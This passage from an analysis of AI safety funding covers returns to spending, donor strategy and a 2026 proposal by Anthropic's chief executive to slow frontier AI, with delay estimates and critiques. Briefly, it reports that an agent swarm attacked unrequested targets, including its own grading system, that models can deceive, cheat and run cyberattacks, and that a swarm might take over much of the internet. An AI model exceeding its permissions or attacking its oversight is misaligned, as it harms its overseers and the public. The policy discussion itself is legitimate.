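Doubling the number of experts gives 1.4 times as much progress. Doubling the time gives twice as much, and if the extra time also lets the field train twice as many experts, it gives 2.8 times as much. To get the same 2.8-fold gain from money alone, the field would need eight times as many experts. The post therefore proposes raising AI safety spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year. A ten-year delay, by the post's guess, would cost AI companies $5 trillion, and they would fight hard to prevent it.

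By this formula, the first extra $200 million buys twice as much progress per dollar as the last $800 million. If returns were logarithmic, the difference would be even larger. So anyone who would fund a large programme but not small grants needs a reason to think that returns increase with size.

The proposal also shows why money isn't enough. If the estimates for 2026 are right, philanthropists alone will spend more than $1.6 billion this year on AI safety, broadly defined. But the number of technical staff has been growing by only about 21% a year. At that rate, it takes eleven years to grow eightfold. So a donor may add more by helping a good researcher start a year earlier than by offering higher salaries to people already in the field.

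Donors who think only a large programme would work can still use small sums. They can promise money if others give enough to reach the minimum, or they can campaign for governments to pay. If a programme would raise the chance of a safe outcome by 5 percentage points, a campaign that makes the programme 0.1 percentage points more likely adds 0.005 points to that chance. That is close to what either grant adds in the example when *m* and *h* are both 30%. Like a single research grant, the campaign will almost certainly make no difference, so someone who rejects research grants for that reason has to reject the campaign too.

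### Slowing down and using the time for safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies slow down and spend the time on safety. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the system that graded their performance. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

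He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because there was no good way to use the time. Studying the alignment of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from them. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

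His plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and coordination with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

This makes advocacy and alignment research look less like competing options. Extra time achieves little if nobody does the research, and the research may be useless if it can't be finished in time. Under the square-root formula, going from two years to three gives 1.5 times as much progress. Getting the same gain from hiring would take 2.25 times as many experts, and the field would need more than four years to reach that number at its recent growth rate.

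Whether an extra year or two is enough depends on the alignment tax. If AGI were five years away, Amodei's extra time would make development take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, a ratio in the range that leading companies seem to assume. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, and to resume slowly if China refuses.

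In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that careful operation won't be enough if the problem is deeper.

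The follow-up essay proposes a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates how much time this and Anthropic's own steps would gain:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
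| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. These are all median estimates and very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the proposed waiting period would provide less than half the shorter of Amodei's two figures, and the rest would have to come from limits that companies or governments haven't agreed on.

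Donors also can't assume that companies will slow down just because their leaders say they should. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before both hoped to sell shares to the public. Amodei could have these motives and still be right about the danger, but they are a reason to fund evaluators and campaigners who don't depend on the companies.

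Companies could do more safety research without waiting for a law. If safety work uses 6% of a company's research compute, doubling it would take only about 6% of the compute used by its other research. The company could also take the compute from what it uses to serve customers, and in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* the choice of source hardly affects the risk when the amount taken is modest. No foundation on the list of funders could afford to buy that much compute, but a campaign that persuaded one large company to set it aside might cost very little.
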